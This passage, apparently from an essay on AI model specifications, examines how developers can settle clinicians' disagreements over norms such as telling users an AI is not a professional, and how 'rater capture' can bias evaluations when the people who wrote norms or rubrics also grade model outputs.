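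*McCulloch* (2023) restored some of the profession's authority. Neil McCulloch died of a heart condition after a cardiologist decided not to offer him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. His family argued that she should at least have discussed it. The Supreme Court held that professional judgment determines which treatments are reasonable, and that the doctor must then discuss those treatments with the patient. If ten treatments are possible but a doctor considers only four reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports her judgment, she doesn't have to mention the other six.

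A developer could divide the work in a similar way. Experts would identify acceptable ways to explain something and give reasons that survive scrutiny, and the model would choose among those ways based on what the reader needs. Experts would then not decide what readers ought to care about, and a dangerous explanation would remain unacceptable even if readers preferred it.

The comparison has limits. A court decides afterwards whether one doctor fell below a minimum standard with one patient, while a spec sets out in advance how a model should talk to everyone. A doctor can also watch the patient's face and look at the medical record, but a chatbot often has only what the user has typed.

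### Common ground or a permitted range

The most cautious approach is to require only what nearly all experts accept. For the dispute about disclaimers, a norm of this kind might be:

> Never claim or imply that you have a professional licence. If the user may be in danger, explain how to get urgent help.

Few clinicians would object to this, and raters would probably agree on whether a response complies. It also protects users from the worst mistakes. But it doesn't settle what a spec should say where experts disagree, because a chatbot that never claims to be a therapist can still leave out the explicit reminder that C considered essential. A spec limited to points of agreement would omit most of what a model needs guidance on, since experts tend to agree on general aims such as clarity but disagree on how to achieve them.

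Another approach is to permit a range, as the judge did in *Bolam*:

> You may say that you are not a professional or leave it out. In either case, suggest professional help when the user needs it.

Under this norm, a rubric can't mark down either psychiatrist's preferred response. The norm suits choices that do little harm either way, such as whether an answer about a tenancy dispute opens with the statute or with the tenant's situation. A developer could add a condition like the one in *Bolitho* and permit a version only if an expert has given a reason for it that others find coherent.

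A range has a more serious drawback for disclaimers, because two people with the same problem could get different responses for no reason anyone could give. Training may also narrow the range. If another criterion rewards short answers, the model will gradually learn to leave out the optional sentence, and C's version would disappear even though the spec still permits it. The developer can check for this by counting how often each permitted version appears in the model's answers.

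### Letting the reader's situation decide

Some experts who disagree about a general rule would agree about particular readers. The norm can then depend on who is asking and why:

> Say that you are an AI and not a professional if the user is under 18, asks for a diagnosis or treatment plan, seems to think you are a clinician, or may be in danger. Otherwise leave it out.

OpenAI already does something similar for teenagers. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe principles added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. When credible risks arise, the model should make clear that AI can offer guidance and information but can't replace real-world care. The draft would also fit what caregivers reported in the study by Huang, Cecil and colleagues, where a disclaimer increased trust in risky situations and reduced it in others.

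However, the model has to detect those situations, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations call for the reminder, and the model detects 45 of them but also gives the reminder in 10% of the other 950. The conditional norm then misses 5 people who needed the reminder and bothers 95 who didn't. A rule that always requires the reminder would miss nobody but would bother all 950. Which norm is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the experts may dispute that too.

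Each condition also creates a new boundary to argue about. For example, clinicians could easily disagree about whether a user who only hints at heavier drinking may be in danger.

The developer could instead let users decide for themselves:

> If the user asks you to stop saying that you are not a professional, stop, unless there are signs of danger.

Letting users choose respects their wishes, much as the court did in *Montgomery*, and doesn't require experts to agree on what everyone should hear. But the model still needs a default for its first reply, so the experts' disagreement still matters for users who never choose. Users who rely on a chatbot too much may also be the most likely to turn the reminder off.

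It also matters how explicitly a user must ask before the model drops the disclaimer. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI distinguishes defaults such as truthfulness, which users can override only with an explicit instruction, from weaker ones such as tone, which the model can adjust from context. If the disclaimer were a weak default, the model might drop it because the user sounded annoyed. Requiring an explicit request would be safer, because the user would at least know what had changed.

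### When it helps to tell people that experts differ

Reporting the disagreement may seem more honest than choosing a side. Scalia and Garner reported disagreement in their guide, which worked because their readers were lawyers who could choose for themselves how to write a brief.

For the disclaimer, a norm of this kind would be rather odd:

> Tell the user that some clinicians want an AI to say that it is not a professional, and that others consider this unnecessary.

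A model that followed this norm would have told the user that it is not a professional, so it would have sided with C. It would also have given a distressed person a debate about chatbots they hadn't asked for. The same thing happens whenever experts disagree about whether to mention something. A model can't tell the woman with advanced cancer that oncologists disagree about giving her survival figures without reminding her of what she wanted to avoid.

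Reporting the disagreement works much better when experts dispute what is true or what the reader should do. If cardiologists disagree about whether a healthy 76-year-old should start taking a statin, the patient can use that information and may want to ask her doctor about it. The model should then give each side's reasons and, if it knows, the share of experts on each side. "Experts disagree" is accurate whether a profession splits 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, but a patient would want to know which.

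### A default with a reason and an owner

A developer can also just decide, and explain the decision:

> In a conversation about the user's mental health, say once, early on, that you are an AI and not a professional, because some users may overestimate how much an AI can know about their situation. The mental health policy lead owns this rule, which is due for review in June 2027.

Stating the reason makes the norm more useful to the model. If a user begins with "I know you're not a therapist", the reason no longer applies in the same way, and the model could sensibly leave out the reminder. Without the reason, it might repeat the reminder mechanically. Critics can also check a stated reason. For example, a reader test could measure whether users overestimate what the AI knows, and whether a one-sentence reminder corrects them.

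The owner of a norm is the person who has to answer objections to it and change it if the objections are good. OpenAI says that a broad group from several departments approves the final changes to its spec. This protects against one person's whims, but someone who objects to a particular norm may not find anybody responsible for it. The published spec could list the owner's job title rather than their name, which would spare them public abuse over an unpopular norm.

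C would be fairly content with this default, while A would think it unnecessary. The norm would therefore impose one clinical view on people whose own therapist might hold the other. It would also affect many of them, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly ChatGPT users and most people probably never change a default. A written reason doesn't prove the decision was good, either, because an owner, like a rater, can decide by instinct and find a respectable reason afterwards.

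### Seven votes out of twelve

A vote would spare the developer from having to choose an owner whose judgment everyone accepts. Suppose twelve clinicians vote, and seven of them support this norm:

> Say at the start of every mental health conversation that you are not a professional.

A majority vote among experts is quick and easy to understand, and no single expert controls the result. It may be good enough for a minor choice that the developer can easily reverse. But a seven-to-five vote is very weak evidence of what clinicians in general think.

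The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values for the share of the whole profession that would vote in favour:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of voters, p is the share in favour, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 12 and p = 7/12, the interval runs from about 32% to 81%. So the vote is compatible with two-thirds of clinicians opposing the norm or four-fifths supporting it.

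Even if clinicians were split exactly in half, a random panel of twelve would produce a majority 77% of the time. The developer would usually get what looks like a decision, but a different panel could easily decide the opposite.

Larger panels narrow the interval slowly. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench, its test of answers about mental health, with more than 80 licensed experts. If 47 of 80 such experts supported the norm, the interval would be about 48% to 69%, which still includes an even split. At the same level of support, the developer would need about 140 votes to rule out an even split.

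Small panels are also a problem for a developer who wants to require only what nearly everyone accepts. If all twelve clinicians agree on something, the interval still extends down to 76%. The developer would need a unanimous panel of 73 to show that at least 95% of the profession probably agrees.

These calculations assume the developer picked the voters at random from the profession. Real panels are made up of people the developer knows or people who answered an invitation, so the true uncertainty is greater.

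The result also depends on which options the experts are given. Five of the seven supporters might have preferred a reminder only when the user is at risk, but they could choose only between a reminder in every conversation and none at all. Voting also gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious warning. If one of the five opponents has seen patients stop talking after a reminder like this, the developer should look into that before counting votes.

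### When everyone should get the same rule

Sometimes a developer should impose one rule even though some experts object. This makes most sense when a mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm, following the rule has few drawbacks, and the user is in no position to choose. A rule to tell anyone who may be about to attempt suicide how to reach emergency help meets all three conditions. Some clinicians may find such a message cold, and the developer should listen to them about the wording. But the developer should keep the message in every response to someone at risk while the disagreement continues.

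A ban on an AI claiming to be a licensed therapist also qualifies. No user needs that lie, and someone who believes it may put off seeing a real therapist. The ban fits how OpenAI uses its hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. These rules are mostly prohibitions, and OpenAI says it limits freedom this way only where it considers it necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

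Requiring the reminder in every conversation is harder to justify. If it drives isolated users away, the requirement could be more dangerous than a looser rule, even though it looks more cautious. Until someone has measured whether this happens, the reminder works better as a default that can change than as a hard rule.

A firm rule only works if the model can detect when it applies. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but still sometimes had trouble with less clear cases, such as requests for stories or roleplay about suicide. A rule like "give emergency information when life is at risk" is therefore more reliable for a user who states a suicide plan than for one who asks for a poem about suicide.

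Models may also fail to follow a rule that nobody disputes. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with the company's spec 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule on regulated advice, which covers fields such as medicine and law. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the result is a reason to test disputed and undisputed norms separately. Otherwise a developer might blame a failure on expert disagreement when the model just didn't follow the rule.

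The developer can also move a disclaimer out of the conversation. A document on the website of the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, lists design principles for a mental health app called Ash. They include clearly disclosing that the app is an AI tool with no professional licence, that it isn't meant for crises, and that it doesn't replace psychotherapy. A permanent on-screen notice could tell every user this without interrupting the conversation. That might satisfy A and part of what C wanted, although people often stop noticing a message that never changes.

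### Finding the criteria that need an expert

Experts have little time, so a developer needs to know which parts of a spec or rubric are worth an expert's attention. Two recent systems help identify those parts in different ways.

*MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of ten people who had helped teams evaluate language models. Experts contributed criteria, but a developer or project leader usually made the final decision about which ones the team used. One participant said the team had kept only the criteria it thought the LLM could apply correctly, which left out part of what the experts knew. Some participants wanted to discuss difficult cases with colleagues but also wanted time to think before the group met.

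The researchers then built MultEval, a website where several people write criteria for an LLM judge together. Someone who wants to change a criterion submits a proposal with example responses. The others can see which verdicts would change, work out why they disagree, and revise the proposal. The system keeps the history of proposals, so a newcomer can find out why a criterion is worded as it is.

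For the disclaimer, A could propose that a referral to a doctor is enough, and the team would see which responses now pass. If one of them was written to a user who plainly believes the chatbot is a therapist, A might accept an exception. Chiang and colleagues tried MultEval with one team of education experts and found that it made the negotiation easier to follow. A trial with a single team can't show whether it also improved the criteria.

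The other system uses disagreement between models to find unclear rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on a codebook, a set of labels and instructions for describing what tutors do in a lesson. Two experts had developed it over six months, meeting weekly to discuss difficult cases. The researchers had six language models use its earliest version to label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions.

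They measured disagreement on each remark by entropy, which is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of models that assigned label i, and n is the number of models. If six models split evenly between two labels, D is 1/2.585, or about 0.39. If they split evenly among three, D is about 0.61. A developer could rank criteria by their average D and send those with the highest averages to experts.

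He and colleagues then compared several ways for experts to help. In the best one, experts labelled some of the disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models using the new codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. When experts instead answered written questions about the unclear rules, the models matched 60.5% of the time.

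The new codebook took only a few additional hours of expert time, but comparing that with six months is a bit generous, because the experts already knew the task well and may have drawn on what they had learned in those meetings. More than a third of the labels were still wrong.

The method depends on experts agreeing on an answer. He et al. note that a model revising the codebook on its own lacks information about which side of a boundary the experts consider correct. In a principled dispute, the experts have no shared view to provide. Disagreement between models can reveal that "appropriate disclaimer" is unclear, but not whether the spec should call for a disclaimer at all.

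Asking one model to play several experts is unlikely to reveal such disputes. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues found that agreement depended more on which model did the labelling than on which expert persona it was given.

### Keeping a record of the dispute

In a 1985 case about warnings to patients, most of the judges in the House of Lords relied on *Bolam* to varying degrees. Lord Scarman agreed with the result but argued that the patient's right to decide should determine what doctors disclose. Thirty years later, in *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court largely adopted his view. The later judges could use Scarman's argument because it was in the published judgments. An expert who loses an argument about a communication norm usually leaves no such record.

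Companies already record changes to their specifications. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec with a changelog, but the changelog doesn't necessarily explain the changes. Mowshowitz quotes an entry from October 2026 that moves the principle on controlling side effects to a lower level of authority, where users can override it. The quoted entry gives no reason, and Mowshowitz, who dislikes the change, had to work out whether it made any practical difference.

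OpenAI's own advice on writing a spec points towards a fuller record. A spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", OpenAI writes, and its staff often found that they could agree after they had written down a trade-off precisely. Where they can't, the precise statement of what they disagree about is worth keeping. For the disclaimer, the record might look like this:

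- **Norm:** Say once, early in a mental health conversation, that you are an AI and not a professional. Stop if the user asks, unless there are signs of danger.
- **Hard rules that still apply:** Never claim a licence. Explain how to get urgent help when life may be at risk.
- **Reason:** Some users may overestimate what an AI can know about them.
- **Support:** Seven of twelve clinicians, all from one country, whom the company invited.
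- **Dissent:** Five clinicians think a referral is enough when the user needs one. Two of them fear that the reminder will make isolated users leave.
- **What would change the norm:** A test in which users who see the reminder are less likely to seek help.
- **Owner and review:** Mental health policy lead, June 2027.

Dissenters should write or approve their own entry in the record, since the people who won the argument may summarise the dissent badly. The record should also state whether dissenters object to the norm itself or only to its wording, because rewording it would satisfy only the second group. Experts who fear for their reputation or contract could remain anonymous to the public while the company keeps their names.

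The model needs only the norm, the reason for it and perhaps an example. A long account of who voted for what might confuse it. The rest can go in a public document alongside the spec, where outside clinicians can check whether the company has described their side fairly.

A record also helps a company decide when to reopen a question. OpenAI wants its spec to be open to revision without becoming an "unstable moving target". A developer who changed the disclaimer norm every time a new psychiatrist joined the panel would confuse users and make results impossible to compare over time. If the record lists the evidence that would change the norm, the owner can reopen the question when that evidence arrives or on the review date. A new panel's seven-to-five vote the other way wouldn't be enough reason to reopen it, because two panels drawn from the same divided profession will often reach opposite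 majorities by chance.

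## What goes wrong when the people who wrote the norms also grade the results?

After a developer trains a model to follow a norm about disclaimers, somebody has to judge whether the model's answers have improved. The clinicians who helped write the norm are an obvious choice because they understand it, already have contracts, and can start immediately. But those who voted for a reminder that the AI is not a professional will probably like answers that contain one, so their approval is weak evidence that users are better off.

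"Rater capture" is a useful label, though not an established term, for ratings that lean towards a norm because the raters helped to make it or depend on the people who did. The label is based on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and both can happen without anyone being dishonest.

Reusing the people who wrote the norms is a different problem from reusing their rubric. Fay's rule is that answers about statins should list no more than three side effects. If she grades answers without any rubric, her taste may still affect her scores, so replacing the rubric may not help. If the developer instead gives her rubric to strangers with no stake in the rule, they will still mark down longer lists because the rubric requires it, so hiring new raters doesn't fix a problem with the rubric.

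### Why co-designers may rate their own norms too highly

People tend to overvalue what they have made. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had people fold paper cranes and frogs and then bid money to keep them. The builders bid an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents. A physician who has spent three months on a spec has put in much more effort, and a low score for the new model would suggest that the effort was wasted.

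Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't fully prevent this, because a co-designer may recognise the style. If Fay wrote sample answers for training, the new model may order its points as she does and use her phrases. Even if she doesn't notice the resemblance, the answers may seem well written to her.

Money can also affect expert judgment. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was larger on the scale that required more judgment. A clinician who hopes an AI company will renew their contract is in a similar position, and grading an explanation also requires a lot of judgment.

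Calibration sessions can spread the co-designers' views to the other graders. Suppose a newcomer gives a 4 to a response without a disclaimer, and a co-designer explains that the rubric's designers meant such responses to get a 2. If the newcomer gives 2s from then on, agreement rises, and the developer may report the higher kappa as evidence of reliability, although the newcomer has only learned what the designers want. Recording everyone's scores before the session would show how much of the agreement it created.

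The criteria can also change while people are grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for building LLM judges. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. This is often useful because real outputs reveal problems nobody anticipated, but it biases the comparison if raters grade the old model first. Fay might mark down the old model's long lists of side effects, then see a well-organised list of eight from the new model and decide that long lists are fine. The new model would get a better score partly because it came second. Raters can prevent this by grading the two models' answers mixed together in random order and regrading earlier answers whenever a criterion changes.

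Finally, a panel can become more favourable without anybody changing their mind. If four of the five clinicians who voted against the disclaimer norm get tired of losing arguments and leave before the grading starts, support rises from 58% (7 of 12) to 88% (7 of 8). The developer should invite the four to grade anyway, and report how many people left and what they thought of the norm.

### What psychotherapy trials show about allegiance

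Psychotherapy researchers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Many trials compare two kinds of therapy, and the people who run a trial have often developed, taught or practised one of them. Psychologists call a researcher's preference for one therapy researcher allegiance. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and the relative success of the therapies. Taken at face value, that correlation would mean allegiance accounts for 72% of the variation in results.

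Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The estimate also depended on whether a review's authors favoured the idea of allegiance bias, so research on allegiance may suffer from the same bias.

The correlation alone doesn't prove bias. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009) pointed out that researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier evidence showed that it works. The therapy's effectiveness would then explain both the researchers' allegiance and the trial's result. To test this, Munder and colleagues (2012) looked at 29 comparisons between trauma-focused therapies that they considered about equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences in effectiveness, it shouldn't have predicted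 the results of these trials, but it explained 12% of the variation. This is fairly good evidence against Leykin and DeRubeis's explanation, though it depends on the therapies being about equally effective.

Allegiance could also affect results without distorting any measurement. Researchers who believe in a therapy may train its therapists better, so their patients recover faster. A developer's experts could similarly put more care into sample answers for a norm they like. The new answers would be better because of the extra work, but the norm would get the credit.

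The size of the effect in therapy trials doesn't carry over directly to AI. Researchers in those trials usually influence the results indirectly, through the design, therapist training and analysis. A co-designer who grades answers produces the scores directly, so the bias could be larger. But blind grading of short answers leaves fewer opportunities for bias than a months-long trial.

### The AI audiologist and its 21-item rubric

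A recent study of hearing care shows what can happen when researchers use the same rubric to train and test a system. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes a patient's history, interprets hearing tests, explains the results and recommends what to do next. It uses GPT-5 without retraining it and consults a "playbook" of 19 written rules.

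The rules came from practice on 73 cases. The system held two text consultations per case with a simulated patient. After each one, a Google model scored the transcript on a 21-item rubric and proposed rules that might improve later consultations. The system kept the rules that seemed to help.

The test used 58 new cases. In each one, the AI and one of 17 practising audiologists each held a consultation with the same simulated patient. Four audiologists then graded the transcripts with the same 21-item rubric, without being told which came from the AI. Two of them scored each transcript. The AI scored higher than the audiologist in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

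The AI's rules came from 146 consultations that the Google model had scored with the rubric, which the human audiologists never saw. This is like letting only one exam candidate practise with the marking scheme.

Some rules closely match the rubric. One requires the AI to end its explanation of test results with a question such as "Does this make sense?", and the rubric gives credit for checking that the patient understands. Another requires it to validate a patient's fear before offering facts, and the rubric gives credit for validating emotions.

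Li and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and write that blind rating doesn't resolve it, because the raters used the same rubric. They also point out that the AI led on all 14 items with graded scores, by 0.90 to 1.92 points. But training used all of these items too, so the broad lead could come from general ability or from learning the rubric.

Reuse of the rubric probably doesn't explain the whole result. On the paper's automated scores, adding the playbook to plain GPT-5 raised the composite by about 0.6 points. If the playbook raised human ratings by the same amount, plain GPT-5 would still have beaten the audiologists by roughly 0.75 points. The AI also led by 1.53 points on interpreting tests, where the playbook added only about 0.1.

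This estimate is shaky because the scores came from the same Google model that had proposed the rules, and Li and colleagues didn't formally check its scores against people's. Plain GPT-5 may also have an advantage on this rubric, because it draws on published guides to medical communication that a language model could have learned. And part of the 0.6 points may be a real improvement, since checking that patients understand is good practice whether or not it earns points.

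The largest lead, 1.92 points, was on practical aids such as a written plan. An audiologist who normally hands patients a leaflet might not think to type one out in a chat. That omission would count as poor communication under the rubric, even though the same audiologist might communicate well in a clinic.

A shared rubric can also miss flaws in the rules themselves. When Li and colleagues reviewed the 19 rules, they found several that clinicians would have to revise before any real use. One covers patients with a new or sudden symptom whom a specialist has already seen. Under this rule, the AI must not recommend urgent referral or treatments such as steroids, with no exception for patients who get worse. This could conflict with guidelines that recommend steroid injections for some patients whose hearing hasn't fully recovered after two to six weeks. Yet the AI did far better than the humans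 on the rubric's item about referring patients appropriately. Both raters failed the AI on this item in one consultation, compared with 17 for the humans. The test cases may not have included patients for whom the rule would be dangerous, but the high score did not reveal the problem.

None of this shows that the raters helped write the rubric. The methods section lists the published guides the rubric draws on but not the people who wrote it. According to that section, the raters received the finished rubric and a 60-minute orientation with three practice cases, and there is no mention of them helping to write it. So the study is an example of a reused rubric, not of people grading results against norms they helped write.

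Some raters had also held human consultations for the study, but none graded their own. If that role biased them, it more likely favored the humans. Three of the seven authors work for a company that develops hearing technology, and a fourth is an intern there, which gave them an interest in favor of the AI.

Blinding kept raters from rewarding or punishing a transcript because it came from an AI, as long as they couldn't guess the source. All four raters favoured the AI, by between 0.64 and 2.34 points depending on the rater. But blinding can't correct a rubric that favours one side, and it may fail if the style reveals the source. An AI that keeps asking "Does this make sense?" could become recognisable after a few transcripts. A developer can check by asking raters at the end to guess the source of each transcript. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding didn't work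 well.

### One clinician network in several roles

OpenAI's work on mental health conversations raises the question of which experts did which tasks. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and more than 170 of them contributed to the update that OpenAI announced in October 2025. Their tasks included writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, advising on the approach and rating the safety of responses from different models. The network also helped produce tests that the company uses internally.

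According to OpenAI, each of the 170 clinicians did "one or more" of these tasks, so each could have done anything from a single task to all of them. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't report how much the groups doing each task overlapped, or whether the raters knew which model had written a response.

The overlap matters because of what the raters were comparing. They judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model. If clinicians wrote ideal responses that shaped the new model and then rated it, any preference for their own style would have helped the new model and not the old one. OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded the tests "independent", which may only mean that they weren't employees. (They also agreed with each other only moderately often, at 71–77%.)

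Automated tests based on the company's own written definitions of good behaviour show larger gains than clinicians' ratings do in all three areas. On emotional reliance, for example, the share of responses that broke the definitions fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, while clinicians saw 42% fewer undesired responses. The gap could mean that the model learned the definitions better than it learned to satisfy clinicians. But it could also come from the different starting points, because the automated tests compared the new model with an earlier GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

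Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcement whether rater capture occurred. OpenAI could fix this by publishing how many of the raters had also written responses or advised on the definitions.

### Law professors with a reason to prefer the losing side

The law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues had even more roles. They wrote the questions and the human answers, then compared those answers with AI answers and preferred the AI answers about 75% of the time. They probably co-wrote the paper too. Sixteen professors from fourteen law schools took part, and the paper's sixteen authors from outside Stanford also come from fourteen institutions. Three of those authors also wrote the casebook that the participants shared.

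The professors were in effect grading their own work, which probably biased them against the AI. The instructions told them that the study would examine whether "we as a contract law teacher collective" preferred answers by teachers or by AI. Professional pride would favour the teachers. So would a familiar style, since professors might recognise how a colleague explains things. The AI won despite these likely biases, which makes the result more convincing.

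The design also avoided some problems, since the professors never judged their own answers and had no rubric that could favour either side. Because the professors were also authors, they could have benefited from the attention a surprising finding attracts, which might have biased them towards the AI answers. But to act on that interest, they would have had to identify those answers. The instructions warned that praise such as "This is a great question!" wasn't a reliable clue, since many professors had written the same thing.

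The fact that the same people wrote the norms and graded the results is therefore not enough to dismiss a result. A reader also has to ask which outcome the raters would have preferred. A developer's co-designers would nearly always have preferred the outcome the developer reports.

### Why co-designers are still worth asking

Excluding co-designers from all grading would be a mistake, because they understand the criteria best. Outsiders may give low scores because they misunderstand a norm. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists read the same rubric on disclaimers in different ways, and the people who wrote the rubric could have told them what it meant.

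Co-designers also notice failures that others miss. Suppose a spec requires answers about statins to warn of a rare muscle condition, and an answer mentions muscle pain but leaves out dark urine, a sign that the patient needs urgent care. An outsider might accept the answer because it mentions muscle pain, but the physician who argued for the warning would see that the most important part is missing.

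So co-designers are well suited to finding faults while a model is in development, but less suited to measuring how much it has improved, particularly if the developer wants to publish the figure.

### Keeping the roles apart

The simplest safeguard is to have different people write the norms and grade the results. Wang, Huang and Dragut (2026) separated the roles in a similar way in *CentaurTA Studio*, for a system that labels passages of text and groups the labels into themes. Three researchers gave the system feedback but never saw the rubric used to score it. Three others wrote that rubric and gave the system no feedback. A table in the paper lists each person's role and experience, so readers can see that nobody did both.

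The separation wasn't complete, because the system also used the rubric scores to decide when to stop refining itself. Accuracy was 90% with this rule and 88% without it, so any benefit was small. But the rule shows how easily a rubric can influence development even when the people are separate.

Separating the people who build a system from those who evaluate it is harder inside a company, where the same person may do both. In *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026), the lead author built and evaluated a workflow in which an AI drafts documents explaining how software is designed. The paper acknowledges the risk of "designing toward one's own criteria". To reduce it, the researchers excluded three people from the interviews: the lead author, a company supervisor closely involved in the design, and the writer of the original document used in the test. They still used the supervisor's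 knowledge by having that person try out the interview first.

The interviews provided a second measure, independent of the rubric. The average rubric score rose from 58% for older, human-written documents to 89% for the AI's drafts, but 11 of the 13 engineers and architects interviewed rejected AI drafts that no human had reviewed. Their trust depended on things the rubric didn't measure, such as how much the AI had to guess and whether the design itself was sound.

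Language models that write and grade should come from different families too, because an LLM judge may give higher scores to text from its own family. In the study by Klatt and colleagues, a Claude model scored both the older documents and the AI's drafts, most of which Claude models had written. Salinas and colleagues avoided this overlap when they used an LLM judge to compare more systems on the law questions, because the judge was a Llama model and none of the systems it ranked were Llama models.

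Outsiders can also grade without the detailed rubric. In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges with 16 criteria to score AI-written reviews of scientific literature, and three experts ranked the reviews without knowing which system had written them. The paper's system scored 4.34 out of 5 on the rubric, against 4.03 for the best competitor, and the experts preferred it to that competitor on 27 of 30 topics. The expert rankings support the rubric scores, although the experts judged literature support, organisation, analytical writing and completeness, which are close to the rubric's four categories. For explanations, a broader question such as "Which answer would you rather give to a patient?" would be a more independent check.

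Another safeguard is to hold some criteria back. If a rubric has 40 criteria, the developer could train on 30 and use the other ten only for the final test. If the share of answers that meet a criterion then rises by 20 percentage points for the 30 and by 5 for the ten, the model has mostly learned the criteria it trained on. The two sets need to be equally difficult to begin with, so the developer should choose the ten at random. All 40 would still reflect the taste of the people who wrote them, so outsiders should write some of the unseen criteria.

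### When co-designers see a gain of 0.9 and outsiders see 0.3

Suppose a developer writes new norms for answers about statins and trains a model on them. The norms' co-designers and a group of outside physicians then grade the same set of answers from the old and new models on a scale of 1 to 7, in random order, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The new model's average grade is 0.9 points higher than the old model's among the co-designers and 0.3 points higher among the outside physicians.

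Rater capture could explain the gap of 0.6, but so could several other things:

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The co-designers use more of the scale | Divide each group's gain by the spread of its scores |
| The co-designers notice real improvements that outsiders miss | Plant known errors in some answers and count who finds them |
| The outsiders misread the criteria | Ask them to explain a sample of their scores |
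| The groups differ in specialty or country | Compare physicians with similar backgrounds |
| The gap is due to chance | Calculate a confidence interval from the differences between raters |

The first explanation could account for the whole gap. If the co-designers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the outsiders' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, each group's gain is 0.75 standard deviations. Both groups would then have seen the same improvement but scored it differently.

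With small panels, the gap between the groups could well be due to chance. Suppose the gain that individual raters see has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. With five raters in each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so there may be no real difference between the groups. With ten in each, it runs from about 0.1 to 1.1. Having the same ten people grade more answers would make each person's average more precise without making the group more representative of its profession.

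The two groups may also disagree on principle. If the developer recruited co-designers who prefer short answers, and most physicians prefer longer ones, both groups may have graded honestly and competently. The outsiders' 0.3 would still better predict what other physicians will think, as long as the developer didn't choose the outsiders for their views.

A stronger test is to choose the co-designers at random. The developer could recruit 20 physicians, have ten of them help write the norms, and ask all 20 to grade the results. Because the two groups would have similar backgrounds and tastes on average, a gap between their grades too large to be chance would have to come from having helped write the norms.

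That experience both teaches people and attaches them to the norms, so the developer would still need to separate the two effects. One way is to include answers that follow the new norms perfectly but contain a medical mistake, such as a wrong dose. If the co-designers have only learned more, they should catch the mistake at least as often as the outsiders. If they miss it more often, the more likely explanation is capture, meaning that they overlook the mistake because the answer looks the way they wanted it to.
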